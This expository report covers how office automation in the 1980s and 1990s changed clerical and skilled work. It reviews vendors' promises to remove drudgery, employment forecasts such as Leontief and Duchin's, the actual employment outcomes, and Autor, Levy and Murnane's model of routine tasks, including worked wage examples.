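# How Earlier Waves of Office Automation Changed Skilled Work

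## Office computing in the 1980s and 1990s, and the promise to remove drudgery

Office automation is the use of computers and communications equipment to handle information, such as by typing letters, keeping accounts, filing and drawing up reports. Offices had used typewriters, adding machines and punched cards for decades before they had computers. In the mid-1970s most people in a large organization had no direct contact with a computer, but by 2000 most office workers had one on their desks. Researchers call this spread of computers and software through workplaces "computerization".

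In *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985), the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency for the US Congress, counted about 45 million Americans in offices and put labor at about 85 percent of the cost of running an office. A machine that saved office workers' time therefore had a very large market. The vendors and consultants who promoted such machines promised that they would take over the drudgery and leave people the skilled work. Most of the research that can test this promise uses American data, though some of the people who made the promise were Canadian or British.

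### What entered the office, and who used it

Computers first changed office work from outside the office. Through the 1960s and most of the 1970s, large organizations kept their machines in data-processing centers, where specialists ran payroll, billing and similar jobs in batches. Clerks entered the data by punching cards or, later, by typing at terminals that could only pass keystrokes to the central computer. John Connell, who directed the industry body Office Technology Research Group, wrote in an article that appears in the Canadian Department of Communications' *General Office Automation Abstracts* (1982) that the processing went to the data center, while the office kept the input, the output and the exceptions. Input could be miserable work. One key-punch operator in the BBC's *How the computer changed the office forever* described her colleagues as nervous wrecks, and explained that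 the supervisor could tell each woman's output from how many boxes of cards she filled.

Word processing started as a way of organizing typists. In the early 1970s IBM and a few management magazines urged firms to move typing from individual secretaries to a central pool. The pool's operators used typewriters that recorded keystrokes on magnetic tape and could retype a corrected page automatically. Word processors with screens followed during the decade and let an operator change a paragraph without retyping the page. A workstation often cost $10,000 or more, so most stayed in the pool and were used by typists.

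Personal computers broke that arrangement. The Office of Technology Assessment dated the change to about 1978 to 1980 in most organizations, when people who were not computer specialists began to use small machines with ready-made software. The spreadsheet, a grid of figures in which changing one number recalculates every number that depends on it, gave managers and analysts a reason to want their own computers. Executives who would never have typed began drafting memos. Much of this was unplanned. In *Personal Computers and the Office of the Future*, a mid-1980s talk to computer managers, James Bair, a manager at the computer maker Hewlett-Packard, estimated that American businesses had about 900,000 personal computers, of which corporate computer departments had installed only 150,000.

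Olson and Turner (1985) observed in *Rethinking Office Automation* that running a specialized word processor took a specialist's skill, but that once word processing became a program on a general-purpose machine, many people in a department could run it. A task that had belonged to typists could then move to anyone with a keyboard.

Most of these machines weren't connected at first, so people moved documents between them by carrying disks or retyping the text. In the mid-1980s, companies began installing networks in large numbers. The networks removed much of that retyping and carried electronic mail. They also let one organization's computer send orders or bills directly to another's, although in 1985 only a few pairs of firms reportedly did this. Internet email spread in the mid-1990s. Expert systems, programs that use rules taken from human specialists to make decisions or recommendations,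 appeared around the same time as these networks, and Bair expected them to be the next wave after the personal computer.

The phases overlapped. Personal computers supplemented central data processing rather than replacing it, so an insurance company in 1988 could have clerks at terminals, a typing pool and an actuary with a spreadsheet in the same building.

### Tasks and occupations: the bookkeeper

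A bookkeeper in 1980 posted invoices to a ledger, worked out the payroll, and reconciled the bank statement by comparing the bank's list of payments with the firm's own and finding the differences. She also chased late payers and explained to the owner why there was no cash in March. Each of these is a task, a unit of work that produces output, and her occupation is the whole set of these tasks.

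Posting, payroll and most reconciliation were routine tasks, meaning that a person could do them by following explicit rules. They were not necessarily easy or badly paid. Payroll with several tax schedules took training, even though it was entirely rule-based. Persuading a customer to pay and deciding whether an odd entry was a mistake or a theft were non-routine tasks, because nobody had been able to write down complete rules for them.

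Automation is the transfer of a task from people to machines, and a job can lose many tasks this way and survive. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could perform. If software could do six of a bookkeeper's ten tasks, her exposure is 60 percent. That figure does not predict her pay or prospects, because her employer might cut her hours, give her other work, or ask for accounts every week instead of every quarter. The Office of Technology Assessment used bookkeeping to illustrate this last kind of effect. Computers made bookkeeping more efficient, but they also let firms track inventory continuously for the first time, which created new work because someone had to use the figures.

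If, by 1995, people with the title of bookkeeper spent their days on inventory reports and almost none of their time on posting, that would be within-occupation change, in which the work changes but the title doesn't. It is separate from any change in the number of bookkeepers, and much harder to see because official statistics count titles. The agency complained in 1985 that federal labor data sorted workers into categories built around older technologies, which makes it hard to tell what automation did to a job.

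### What the promoters promised

The sales case for office automation began with a complaint that offices had been left behind. *Word Processing* (1977), an issue of the business computing newsletter EDP Analyzer, observed that the office looked much as it had 60 years earlier and announced a revolution. According to a popular statistic, the average office worker had about $2,000 of equipment, compared with $25,000 for a factory worker and $50,000 for a farm worker. The argument was that investing more per office worker would raise output. Olson and Turner, who reported these figures, found the reasoning plausible but not compelling.

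Promoters of office automation first targeted typing. By the end of the 1970s they had turned to managers and professionals, because firms spent the most on them. Connell put this group at more than 70 percent of office costs and thought that firms had done "virtually nothing" about its productivity. The EDP Analyzer (1978) likewise gave managers' productivity as the main stated reason for automating an office. In 1977 the Butler Cox Foundation, a British research service for large computer users, had listed its aims for office technology by type of worker. For staff whose key role was planning or designing, the aim was to free more time for that role. For clerical workers and typists, the list offered better systems and procedures but did not mention freeing their time.

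The best-known figures came from Harvey Poppel, a consultant at Booz Allen & Hamilton. In his *Harvard Business Review* article *Who Needs the Office of the Future?*, Poppel (1982) argued that the right office systems could remove many of the frustrations and unproductive activities of office staff. The article drew on a study his firm ran in 1980, which Blake (1987) described in detail in *Productivity Measurement Methods and Tools*. The study took a little over 11 months, cost about $1.5 million and covered some 300 managers and professionals in 15 cases: 14 large manufacturers, banks and insurers, and one US government agency. Each participant carried a credit-card-sized buzzer set to go off every 20 minutes. When it sounded, they wrote down what they had been doing and rated on a nine-point scale how good a use of their time it was.

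According to this record, managers and professionals spent about 25 percent of their time on activities the consultants classed as non-productive. Olson and Turner, summarizing Poppel, add that these workers spent half their time on activities not directly related to their function, and that Poppel blamed poor clerical support and a lack of information.

Blake then reports a forecast that office automation would save an average of 15 percent, but it is not entirely clear whether this means 15 percent of non-productive time or of all working time. His wording points to non-productive time, which would make the saving less than 4 percent of the working week. However, he also reports that well-trained staff could save up to 9 percent of all their time within two years, and the two figures are consistent only if the 15 percent also refers to total time.

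The diary was a decent way to find out how people spent the day, but it could not show what they produced. Blake gave the example of a person who spends a quarter of the day preparing documents. That figure does not show how many documents there were or whether anyone read them. The 15 percent saving was a projection by a firm that sold advice on such things. Booz Allen's consultants did not promise that saved time would go to better work. They listed several possible uses for it, including more output, higher quality, a better working life and fewer staff, and left each company to choose according to its strategy.

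Two other analysts, Peter Sassone and Perry Schwartz, divided the working time of 587 people in four departments by the level of skill the work required, then estimated how automation would change the proportions. The table groups their categories, as Blake reproduced them, into three.

| Share of working time, before → expected after | Management and professional work | Administrative, support and clerical work | Non-productive time |
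|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 59% → 70% | 23% → 20% | 18% → 10% |
| Senior professionals | 63% → 73% | 25% → 19% | 12% → 8% |
| Junior professionals | 61% → 71% | 27% → 21% | 12% → 8% |

Most of the managers' expected gain came from reducing wasted time, and relatively little from reducing support work, meaning typing, filing, scheduling and similar tasks that serve someone else's main work. Sassone and Schwartz expected almost no change for secretaries, whose clerical work would rise from 76 to 78 percent of their time.

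They then converted the shift into dollars by assuming that workers are worth what they cost. For example, if a secretary costs $20,000 a year for 2,000 hours and spends 85 percent of them on clerical work, an hour of clerical work is worth 20,000 / (0.85 × 2,000), or $11.76. A professional who costs $40,000 for the same hours spends 50 percent of them on professional work, 35 percent on clerical work and the rest on nothing useful. The 700 clerical hours are worth about $8,230 at the secretary's rate, which leaves about $31,770 for 1,000 hours of professional work, or $31.77 an hour. Each hour that moves from clerical to professional work is therefore worth about $20 more to the firm. The arithmetic is correct, but the firm gains the $20 only if the professional actually spends the hour on professional work.

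Don Tapscott, a researcher at Bell-Northern Research in Toronto, made the most ambitious version of the case. In *The Office of the Future and Knowledge Worker Productivity* (1981), he argued that the greatest potential lay beyond cheaper typing, in "the augmentation of the abilities and effectiveness of 'knowledge workers'", by which he meant managers and other professionals who process, retrieve and communicate information. He claimed that office computing would make people better at their remaining tasks, as well as removing some tasks as automation usually does.

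Unlike most promoters, he had evidence from a trial. In September 1979, with money from Bell Canada, his group gave 19 employees a system with electronic mail, text editing and information retrieval, and compared them with 26 others before and after. His fuller account, an article in a second volume of the Department of Communications' *General Office Automation Abstracts* (1982), reports an average saving of almost 10 percent of the working day from better communication alone, for example from fewer failed phone calls. In most cases the saved time "appeared to have been reinvested" in more or better work.

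This is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. The trial had no random assignment, and three of its 19 participants were members of the research staff. After the trial, users judged more of their time to be useful, but not more of it to be important. They also reported typing and editing 75 percent of what they wrote, which means that managers and professionals were doing a good deal of typing. Tapscott took this as a sign that they liked the technology, and it may have been.

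Promoters had less to offer office support workers, the secretaries, typists, bookkeepers and clerks whose tasks the machines were to take over first. Connell did propose that if a word processor took over a secretary's typing, she could take on some of her manager's duties, which would enrich her job and free the manager for "more pressing matters". He also expected that as machines absorbed routine tasks, "the remaining work tends to be more intellectual". Other promoters were more direct about the gain to employers. The Butler Cox Foundation's *Office Systems* (1984) offered large organizations a possible cut of more than 20 percent in managerial and professional costs. An organization could hardly cut the cost of its professionals by a fifth and also give each of them more time for professional work without employing fewer of them.

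### Three claims that evidence can test

The drudgery-relief prediction is the claim that automation removes the tedious part of skilled jobs and that the time saved goes to the skilled part. As its promoters used it, with job enrichment for secretaries added on, it bundles together three claims:

1. Routine tasks shrink.
2. The time saved goes to skilled work.
3. The workers whose tasks the machines take over share in the gain.

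Office automation could reduce routine work, as promised, without giving the people who had done it better work. A firm could automate its bookkeeper's ledger posting, give her nothing better to do, and then dismiss her.

A fall in the total hours people spend on routine tasks would be evidence that automation reduces such work, whether because each worker does less of it or because fewer people hold jobs made up of it. Stable or rising hours would count against the claim, and might occur if easier revision led people to ask for more drafts. Researchers have to count the hours spent on a task no matter who does it. If a typing pool closes and its managers start typing, statistics on typists alone will overstate the decline in typing, because the managers now do some of it.

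Testing the claim about saved time requires comparing the same people, or at least the same jobs, before and after automation. The Sassone-Schwartz table would settle the question if it had measurements in place of the "expected" figures. If the share of time managers and professionals spent on skilled work rose from around 60 percent to 70, the promoters were right. They were wrong if the share stayed the same or fell, or if firms used the saving to cut payroll. Bair, who was on the promoters' side, accepted that saved time benefits a corporation only when people reinvest it in another activity useful to the corporation. A rise in an office's average skill level is weaker evidence than it looks, because dismissing the clerks raises the average without freeing any of the remaining workers' time.

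A study testing whether typists, clerks and bookkeepers shared the gain should follow those workers themselves, including the ones who left. Higher pay, steadier employment or moves into better jobs would support the claim, while lower pay, lost jobs or a gain that went entirely to other employees, owners or customers would count against it. Average pay in the occupation is a poor guide because it rises when the least experienced bookkeepers lose their jobs, even if nobody gets a raise.

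## What forecasters expected and what happened to office employment

Between 1981 and 1982 the number of office support workers in the United States fell, for the first time in about 25 years. Earlier recessions had only slowed its growth. Word processors were spreading through offices, but the economy was also in its deepest recession since the 1930s, and the employment figures could not show how much each contributed to the fall. Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, thought the recession was the more likely cause, because the number of secretaries began to grow again in 1983.

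Other forecasters expected computers to do much more. Forecasts made from 1983 to 1985 ranged from a prediction that office support jobs would grow by about a quarter nationally by 1995 to one that the insurance industry would lose more than a third of its office support jobs by 2000.

The optimistic forecast came from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that compiles employment figures. The Bureau projected how fast each industry would grow and assumed each would keep roughly its usual mix of occupations, which staff then adjusted by judgement. The Office of Technology Assessment complained that this method hardly accounted for technology. For accountants, the Bureau assumed that no technological change would affect employment. For bookkeepers, it expected a rapid rise in the volume of business to offset the effect of computers.

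### How Leontief and Duchin's model worked

In 1984, Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin, economists at New York University, produced the most elaborate of the pessimistic forecasts. They used an input-output model, which starts from a table of how much each industry buys from every other industry to make one unit of its own output. The table lists, for example, how much steel, electricity and insurance it takes to make a car.

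The calculation had three steps. Leontief and Duchin took the Bureau's forecast of final demand, meaning the goods and services that end users would buy. They worked out how much every industry would have to produce to meet it, including what industries sell to each other and the equipment they need in order to expand. Then they converted output into jobs:

jobs in an occupation = the sum, over all industries, of (workers in that occupation per unit of output × the industry's output)

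Leontief and Duchin's model represented the effect of computers mainly as a change in the number of workers needed per unit of output. They set those numbers themselves, using case studies where they could find them and their own judgement elsewhere. In their fast-automation scenario, a given amount of output required 65 percent as many stenographers, typists and secretaries in 1990 as in 1977, and 45 percent as many in 2000. The model then calculated the effects of these estimates across the whole economy. Hunt and Hunt warned that its elegance could lead readers to credit the model with a prediction that came from the assumptions.

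Some of Leontief and Duchin's results look alarming mainly because of the baseline they used. Their fast-automation scenario had 45 percent fewer clerical jobs in 2000 than the baseline, which assumed no technological progress after 1980 and needed more workers than the country would have. They therefore ran another scenario that kept the fast automation but cut demand until the available workforce could meet it. In that scenario, clerical jobs fell by only 1.4 percent between 1982 and 1995, while total employment rose by 34 percent.

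Nobody believed the same scenario's projection that the number of farmers and farm workers would rise by 46 percent after mostly falling for a century. Computers were the model's only source of higher productivity, and they did little for farming, so feeding more people required more farmers. The Office of Technology Assessment found another flaw in the model, which ignored imports and assumed that domestic production met all demand.

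### The arithmetic of the typist forecast

Leontief and Duchin put typists' exposure to word processing at 100 percent. They assumed it would save 80 percent of the labor, reach 70 percent of typists by 1990, and create no lasting new work.

If 100 typists have a fixed amount of typing to do and 70 of them get word processors, the work of those 70 needs only a fifth of the labor, so 14 people can do it. The other 30 carry on as before. That leaves work for 44 typists, and 56 jobs are lost.

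Secretaries fared better in the model because typing was only part of their work. Leontief and Duchin assumed that 24 percent of secretaries typed full time and the rest spent a fifth of their time typing, so typing took up about 39 percent of all secretarial work. Saving 80 percent of typing time for 70 percent of secretaries reduces the labor needed by about 22 percent. Networks and other office equipment reduced it further. According to Hunt and Hunt, technology and shifts between industries eliminated 41 percent of secretaries' jobs in the model between 1982 and 1995, while economic growth added 34 percent, for a net loss of 7 percent.

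The 80 percent saving was the least well-supported number in the calculation. Such a saving means that an hour of work yields five times as much, which matched the low end of a claim in an unsigned 1978 article in a trade magazine, *Administrative Management*, that word processing could raise output by 500 to 1,000 percent. Leontief and Duchin also cited two studies that supported savings of up to 50 percent, one of them at a Wall Street law firm, and a report of a 20 percent saving at a research organization. They did not explain why they chose the highest figure. When the Office of Technology Assessment surveyed companies' and government agencies' own plans for office automation, it repeatedly found a saving of 15 percent for complex procedures, which it also could not document.

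The assumption that there would be no new work matters almost as much. Leontief and Duchin accepted that people might ask for more typing at first, but thought good management would stop it. Hunt and Hunt called this assumption untenable. Word processors are ideal for redrafts, form letters and updated reports, and firms bought them partly because they had more of that work to do.

Suppose people whose typing is done on word processors ask for more drafts, and the amount of that typing doubles. It then takes 28 typists instead of 14, and the total rises from 44 to 58. If word processors save less labor per page, the extra drafts can offset the job losses completely. The table shows how many of the original 100 typists would have work if 70 percent of the original typing moved to word processors.

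| Labor saved on each page | No new typing | 50% more typing on word processors | Twice as much typing on word processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 44 | 51 | 58 |
| 50% | 65 | 83 | 100 |
| 20% | 86 | 114 | 142 |

So the same machine, used by the same share of typists, could eliminate more than half of the jobs or increase them by 42 percent. Doubling is probably too high, since a second draft on a word processor requires typing only the changes, but some increase is plausible. The Office of Technology Assessment reported some evidence that support staff in large law firms had grown several times faster than legal staff after the firms adopted word processing.

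Hunt and Hunt had other objections. An office with one secretary could not cut its secretarial staff by four-fifths, however fast she typed. Banks and insurers already had many word processors, so they could not make the same gains again. If automation made office work so much cheaper, the prices of services that use a lot of it would fall and customers would buy more of them, but Leontief and Duchin took their growth in demand from a forecast that did not assume such a change. Equipment also had to be bought, maintained and repaired, and people had to learn to use it.

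Their own evidence came from the decade before the personal computer. Between 1972 and 1982, the clerical share of jobs rose slightly within the average industry. It fell in finance, one of the heaviest users of computers, but the growth of finance and of the economy as a whole added more than six times as many clerical jobs there as the falling share removed. They concluded that office support jobs would keep growing, at a rate "average to slightly below average" for all jobs.

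### Banks, insurers and a forecast of artificial intelligence

In a 1984 study for the US Department of Labor, J. David Roessner and a team at the Georgia Institute of Technology tried to look further ahead. They covered only banking and insurance, but those two industries employed more than a fifth of all clerical workers.

Roessner thought official job descriptions were too closely tied to existing machines. His team broke clerical work into six functions (input, processing, output, database, communications and monitoring), so that typing a letter and entering a claim might both count as input. They forecast what technology would be able to do, presented their assumptions to eight experts in each industry, and estimated among themselves how much time each kind of clerk would save.

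The forecasters expected optical scanners and voice recognition to be in widespread use by 1992, making it unnecessary to key in text and data. Artificial intelligence would follow, with "self-generating" software by 1998. In Hunt and Hunt's account of the most likely scenario, banks needed 1.1 million clerical workers in 1980 and would need 2.0 million in 2000 if they still used 1980 methods. Technology would save 59 percent of that labor, so banks would need only 824,000, or 25 percent fewer than in 1980. In insurance the number would fall 39 percent, from 924,000 to 568,000. The Office of Technology Assessment, however, gave the study's figures for the two declines as 10 and 22 percent.

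Banks would have more clerical staff in 1990 than in 1980. Almost all of the fall in employment would come in the following decade, as annual productivity gains rose from about 1.5 percent in the early 1980s to more than 4 percent in the late 1990s. Because demand grew by the same amount each year, these accelerating gains eventually had to reduce employment.

The estimates also varied suspiciously little between jobs. By 2000, a bank's filing and data entry clerks were expected to need 39 percent as much time as in 1980 to do the same work, and its secretaries 46 percent. Past changes had differed much more between jobs. Between 1970 and 1978, computer operators' share of bank employment had more than doubled, while file clerks' share had fallen by a quarter. Hunt and Hunt suspected that the six functions were too general to capture the differences between jobs. They also thought it foolish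 to base policy on the future abilities of artificial intelligence, which was still in research laboratories after three decades.

Matthew Drennan (1983) instead mostly extended past trends. He projected that clerical jobs in six industries that relied heavily on offices would grow by about a third between 1978 and 1990, more slowly than total employment in those industries.

The Office of Technology Assessment reviewed most of these forecasts in 1985 and gave a qualitative forecast of its own. It expected automation to reduce the labor needed for each piece of information but increase the amount of information to handle. It thought the most likely result was slower growth in the number of office jobs "and even eventually an absolute reduction", possibly beginning before 2000. It expected data entry to decline most, because scanners and direct links between computers would remove the need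 to key in the same data repeatedly. It also thought that growth in some management jobs might slow sharply or reverse, because there would be fewer people to supervise and each manager could keep track of more of them.

### What happened to employment

The long rise in office support's share of American jobs stopped at about the time these forecasts appeared. NBER's *Computerization's Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* (2022), a summary of research by the economists Marcus Dillender and Eliza Forsythe, reports that office and administrative support made up under 12 percent of jobs in 1950 and about 17 percent at its peak, around 1980. By 2019 the share had returned to its 1950s level. The summary attributes the decline to the mass adoption of personal computers. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but a national share alone can't separate the effect of computers from that of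 other changes, such as the growth of industries that employ few clerks.

The number of office workers did not fall at first, even though their share of employment did. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by major occupation and sex, 1983 and 2002 annual averages* gives the figures for the two decades when computers reached most desks.

| Occupational group | 1983 | 2002 | Change in number |
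|---|---|---|---|
| All employed people | 100.8 million | 136.5 million | +35% |
| Administrative support, including clerical | 16.4 million (16.3%) | 18.2 million (13.3%) | +11% |
| Executives, administrators and managers | 10.8 million (10.7%) | 20.6 million (15.1%) | +91% |
| Professional specialties | 12.8 million (12.7%) | 21.9 million (16.1%) | +71% |

Secretaries, typists and file clerks are in the administrative support group, and accountants are in the same group as managers. If administrative support had kept its 1983 share of employment, it would have had about 4 million more workers in 2002. Most of that difference comes from jobs that were never created rather than from dismissals. Some occupations within the group could shrink a great deal while others grew.

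The table covers 1983 to 2002 because the government changed its occupational codes just before and just after that period. The earlier change moved cashiers, for example, from clerical work to sales. Mellor (1985), an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, warned that even categories that kept their names could differ in content: the new "economists" category included only about three-quarters of the people the old codes would have placed in it. The next change, in January 2003, completely broke comparability with earlier figures, according to the Bureau's *Historical CPS employment for 1983-99*. Under the newer codes, the Bureau counted 19.0 percent of the 163.5 million people employed in 2025, or about 31 million, in management, business and financial occupations. That group also includes accountants, but its boundaries are different, so the increase from 15.1 percent isn't all growth.

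This record gives some indirect support to the promoters' first claim, that routine tasks would shrink. The figures count job titles, so they miss any typing that managers took over.

### Which forecasts were wrong, and how

The forecasts cover 13 years and the official series covers 19, so comparing annual growth rates is fairest. The Leontief-Duchin figure for office support excludes cashiers to match the official count. On that basis, the Leontief-Duchin total for 1982 was 16.5 million, close to the official 16.4 million for 1983.

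| Growth per year | All jobs | Office support | Managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics forecast, 1982–95 | 1.7% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Leontief-Duchin forecast, 1982–95 | 2.3% | −0.4% | 0.8% |
| Outcome, 1983–2002 | 1.6% | 0.5% | 3.5% |

The Bureau was almost exactly right about the economy, but office support grew at less than a third of the rate it expected. Hunt and Hunt made a milder version of the same mistake. They were right that the number of jobs would keep rising and that Leontief and Duchin had exaggerated, but growth was a third of the national rate, well short of the "slightly below average" they forecast. They had good reasons to expect typist losses smaller than 56 in 100, but they went on to predict that computers would hardly matter.

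Leontief and Duchin's forecasts were more accurate than their assumptions justified. They correctly predicted that the office support share of employment would fall, while the Bureau expected almost no change. But they overestimated the decline. Excluding cashiers, they forecast a fall of about 4.5 percentage points in 13 years, and the share actually fell by 3 points in 19. Their forecast for the number of office support jobs was also closer to the outcome than the Bureau's, but this was partly luck. They predicted much faster growth in total employment than occurred, which offset some of their exaggerated job losses.

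Roessner's main error was timing. His forecast of steep losses in the 1990s depended on a breakthrough like programs that could write useful software from a plain request, which arrived in the 2020s, not in 1998. National totals don't show what happened to clerks in banks and insurers, but office support employment was growing nationally at the time, which makes a fall of about a third across the two industries look unlikely.

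The Office of Technology Assessment came closest on office support, predicting slower growth and perhaps an eventual decline. Growth did slow, and office support's share of employment fell, though the number of jobs had not fallen by 2002. The forecast was also vague, which made it hard to get wrong.

Nearly all the forecasters underestimated the growth in managers. In Leontief and Duchin's fast-automation scenario, managers fell from 9.5 percent of jobs in 1978 to 7.2 percent in 2000. Drennan expected "a marked curtailment of growth", and the Office of Technology Assessment thought that hierarchies might flatten. Instead, the number of managers nearly doubled. More generous job titles may explain some of the increase, but probably not all of it. The Bureau expected the number of managers to grow slightly faster than the workforce as a whole, but at only about half the rate that occurred.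 Drennan's own figures, which Hunt and Hunt reproduced, also showed managers growing slightly faster than total employment in his six industries, which seems inconsistent with his warning.

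## How computers took over tasks that follow explicit rules

Most forecasters of the 1980s estimated how much labor computers would save in each occupation. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), Autor, Levy and Murnane instead asked which tasks a computer could perform and how cheap computing changed the value of the tasks it could not perform.

Autor and colleagues traced the computer back to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns by following instructions on punched cards. One surviving program uses more than 10,000 cards to weave a silk portrait of Jacquard. The loom could do elaborate work, but only if someone had specified every step in advance. Autor and colleagues argued that the same was true of computers two centuries later. Computers could therefore replace people in routine tasks such as record-keeping, calculation and repetitive customer service.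 They could not replace people in persuading, managing, diagnosing illness or legal writing, because people do these things without being able to state the rules they follow.

Computers could still make people better at such non-routine tasks. A lawyer who can search the literature thoroughly does better research, and a manager with up-to-date market information makes better decisions. Economists call two inputs complements when having more of one makes the other more productive. If routine information work and management are complements, firms have a reason to employ more managers when routine information work becomes cheaper, and they did employ more.

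In the nineteenth century, new technology greatly increased the demand for clerks, because it created more information and only people could process it. Computers also increased the amount of information, but they could process much of it.

### The model and a worked example

Autor and colleagues put the argument into one equation:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−b) × L_N^b

Q is output, L_R is routine labor, C is computers and L_N is non-routine labor. The number b lies between 0 and 1 and sets the share of revenue that goes to non-routine work.

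Adding L_R and C means that computers can replace routine labor one for one. Either a clerk or a machine can post the ledger, so the firm won't pay the clerk more than the machine would cost. Firms employ clerks as long as computers cost more, but once computers are cheaper, the price of computing sets the routine wage. Multiplying by L_N means that the firm also needs non-routine work, which becomes more productive as routine input grows.

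Suppose that b = 0.5, output sells for $20 a unit, and a unit of routine work costs $10. Let θ be the ratio of routine input, from people and computers together, to non-routine input. Firms add each input until one more unit brings in only what it costs, which gives two wages:

routine wage = (1 − b) × $20 × θ^(−b) = $10 / √θ

non-routine wage = b × $20 × θ^(1−b) = $10 × √θ

At the start θ is 1 and both wages are $10. Then the price of computing halves:

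1. The routine wage falls from $10 to $5, because firms can buy the same work from a computer at that price.
2. Firms add routine input until $10 / √θ equals $5. That happens when θ is 4, so the ratio of routine to non-routine input has quadrupled.
3. The non-routine wage rises to $10 × √4, or $20, which is double what it was.

A firm that uses 100 units of routine input and 100 units of non-routine work makes 100 units of output, worth $2,000. If it increases routine input to 400 units and keeps non-routine work the same, it makes 200 units, worth $4,000.

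The change in wages also moves people from routine to non-routine work. In the model, anyone can do either kind, but people differ in how good they are at each. When both paid $10, people chose the kind they could do more of. Once routine work pays $5 and non-routine work pays $20, anyone who can do more than a quarter as much non-routine work as routine work earns more from the non-routine work. People therefore leave routine work even though firms use far more routine input, and computers make up the difference.

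Workers who switch to non-routine work can still lose pay. Suppose a clerk can do one unit of routine work an hour, or 0.4 units of non-routine work. She used to earn $10 an hour. Now she can earn $5 by staying or $8 by switching, so she moves to skilled work and takes a pay cut. Only people at least half as productive in non-routine work as in routine work avoid a loss. Even if the promoters of office automation were right that routine labor would shrink and people would move to skilled work, in this model they could be wrong that the people whose tasks the machines took over would share in the gain.

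The equation does not describe wages literally. Autor and colleagues cited an estimate that the real price of computing power had fallen more than a trillionfold, and clerks' pay had not. Assuming that computers replace workers one for one makes the mechanism easy to see, but the argument depends only on the weaker assumption that computers replace people more easily in routine tasks than in non-routine ones. The model also leaves out how managers combine the remaining tasks into jobs, which the same economists studied at a large bank. It also omits differences in how much training routine tasks take, which a later model of expertise addresses.

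The model makes testable predictions. As computing gets cheaper, industries and occupations that started with more routine work should invest more in computers. Those that invest most should show the largest shift of labor from routine to non-routine tasks.

### Scoring jobs from 1960 to 1998

To test these predictions, Autor and colleagues needed a record of what people did at work over four decades. They used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which the US Department of Labor first published in 1939 to help employment offices place job seekers. The department's examiners observed workplaces and rated more than 12,000 detailed occupations on 44 characteristics. Autor and colleagues chose five of these ratings to measure five types of task.

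They attached the 1977 edition's ratings to workers in census and survey data and ranked the results against the 1960 workforce. This method sets the 1960 average for every type of task at 50. A later score of 44 means that the average job was at about the 44th percentile of the 1960 distribution.

| Type of task | Rating that stands for it | 1960 | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
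| Non-routine analytic | Mathematical reasoning | 50.0 | 51.9 | 53.2 | 56.2 | 58.7 |
| Non-routine interactive | Direction, control and planning | 50.0 | 50.7 | 53.3 | 58.6 | 62.2 |
| Routine cognitive | Work to set limits, tolerances or standards | 50.0 | 53.1 | 51.8 | 48.3 | 44.4 |
| Routine manual | Finger dexterity | 50.0 | 53.5 | 53.8 | 52.3 | 49.2 |
| Non-routine manual | Coordination of eye, hand and foot | 50.0 | 46.2 | 44.4 | 41.8 | 41.3 |

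Routine cognitive tasks, which include most bookkeeping and clerical work, increased in the 1960s and then declined. The decline was much steeper for women, who held most office support jobs. Women's average for these tasks fell from 58.2 in 1970 to 41.6 in 1998, while men's fell from 50.8 to 46.6.

This table shows only movement between occupations. A bookkeeper in 1998 has the same score as one in 1977, however much the job changed.

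The ratings are also crude. A billing-machine operator and a toolmaker both work to set standards, but that doesn't mean anyone could write down complete rules for making tools. Autor and colleagues checked their choice of ratings by combining each one with several related ones. The general pattern held, but the link between computers and the decline of routine cognitive tasks was statistically significant only in the 1990s. The link between computers and interactive tasks was already significant in the 1960s, before office computing could plausibly have caused it.

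### Which industries and workers changed

Industries that had relied most on routine tasks adopted computers faster. For each additional 10 percentage points in the routine share of an industry's tasks in 1960, the share of its workers using computers in 1997 was, on average, about 13 percentage points higher. Still, the routine share explained only a tenth of the variation in computer use between industries.

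The industries where computer use grew fastest also moved furthest from routine to non-routine tasks. In the 1990s, routine cognitive tasks fell by 3.6 percentiles per decade within the average industry. The statistical estimate implies a fall of only 0.1 in an industry where computer use did not grow. By this estimate, computers account for nearly all of the average decline, although they explain little of why some industries changed more than others. The relationship between computer use and task change was weaker in each earlier decade and was not statistically significant in the 1960s.

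Autor and colleagues tested whether computer use merely reflected heavy investment in general or the arrival of better-educated workers. They found that other capital spending explained little of the change in tasks. Between 1980 and 1998, shifts among workers with the same education made up 92 percent of the decline in routine cognitive tasks that computer use could explain. Hiring more graduates in place of other workers accounted for the other 8 percent.

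High school graduates in industries that computerized quickly moved out of routine tasks and toward interactive ones. The amount of analytic work they did showed no relationship to computerization. People without degrees apparently moved into skilled work that involved coordinating and dealing with others more than mathematics.

These checks make the computer explanation more credible, but they can't prove it, because firms chose when to buy computers and many reorganized their work at the same time. The economists themselves regarded adopting computers and changing tasks as decisions that each firm made together.

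### How much of the demand for graduates the model explains

Between 1970 and 1998, American employers' demand for college graduates grew by almost 4 percent a year relative to their demand for other workers. Economists infer that demand has grown when graduates become more plentiful but their relative pay does not fall.

Autor and colleagues estimated how much of this growth came from changes in tasks. They first estimated how the graduate share of employment varied with the mix of tasks across industries and occupations. They then applied that relationship to the task changes that accompanied computer use, and compared the result with the total growth in demand.

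In their abstract, Autor, Levy and Murnane attribute to computerization 60 percent of the shift in demand toward college graduates from 1970 to 1998. In their detailed results, however, computer-related movement between occupations explains 20 to 25 percent over that period. The higher figure comes from 1980 to 1998, for which they could add changes within occupations. Together the two explain 60 to 90 percent, depending on how easily firms can substitute graduates for other workers. A working-paper version (Autor, Levy and Murnane 2001) put the share at 30 to 40 percent for 1970 to 1998, so the estimate is sensitive to method.

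The estimate of the computers' contribution also depends on a guess about what would have happened without them. According to the statistical relationship, computers changed tasks inside occupations enough to raise the graduate share of employment by 1.4 percentage points per decade. The changes that government examiners recorded inside occupations would have lowered it by 0.1 points. Both figures can be right only if non-routine tasks would have declined inside occupations without the spread of computers. When the model uses all the recorded task changes instead of predictions from computer use, it explains about 40 to 63 percent of the growth in demand for graduates from 1980 to 1998. That is still a large share, and probably a safer figure to use. The economists called their calculation of the computers' contribution "primarily illustrative".

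### Changes inside occupations

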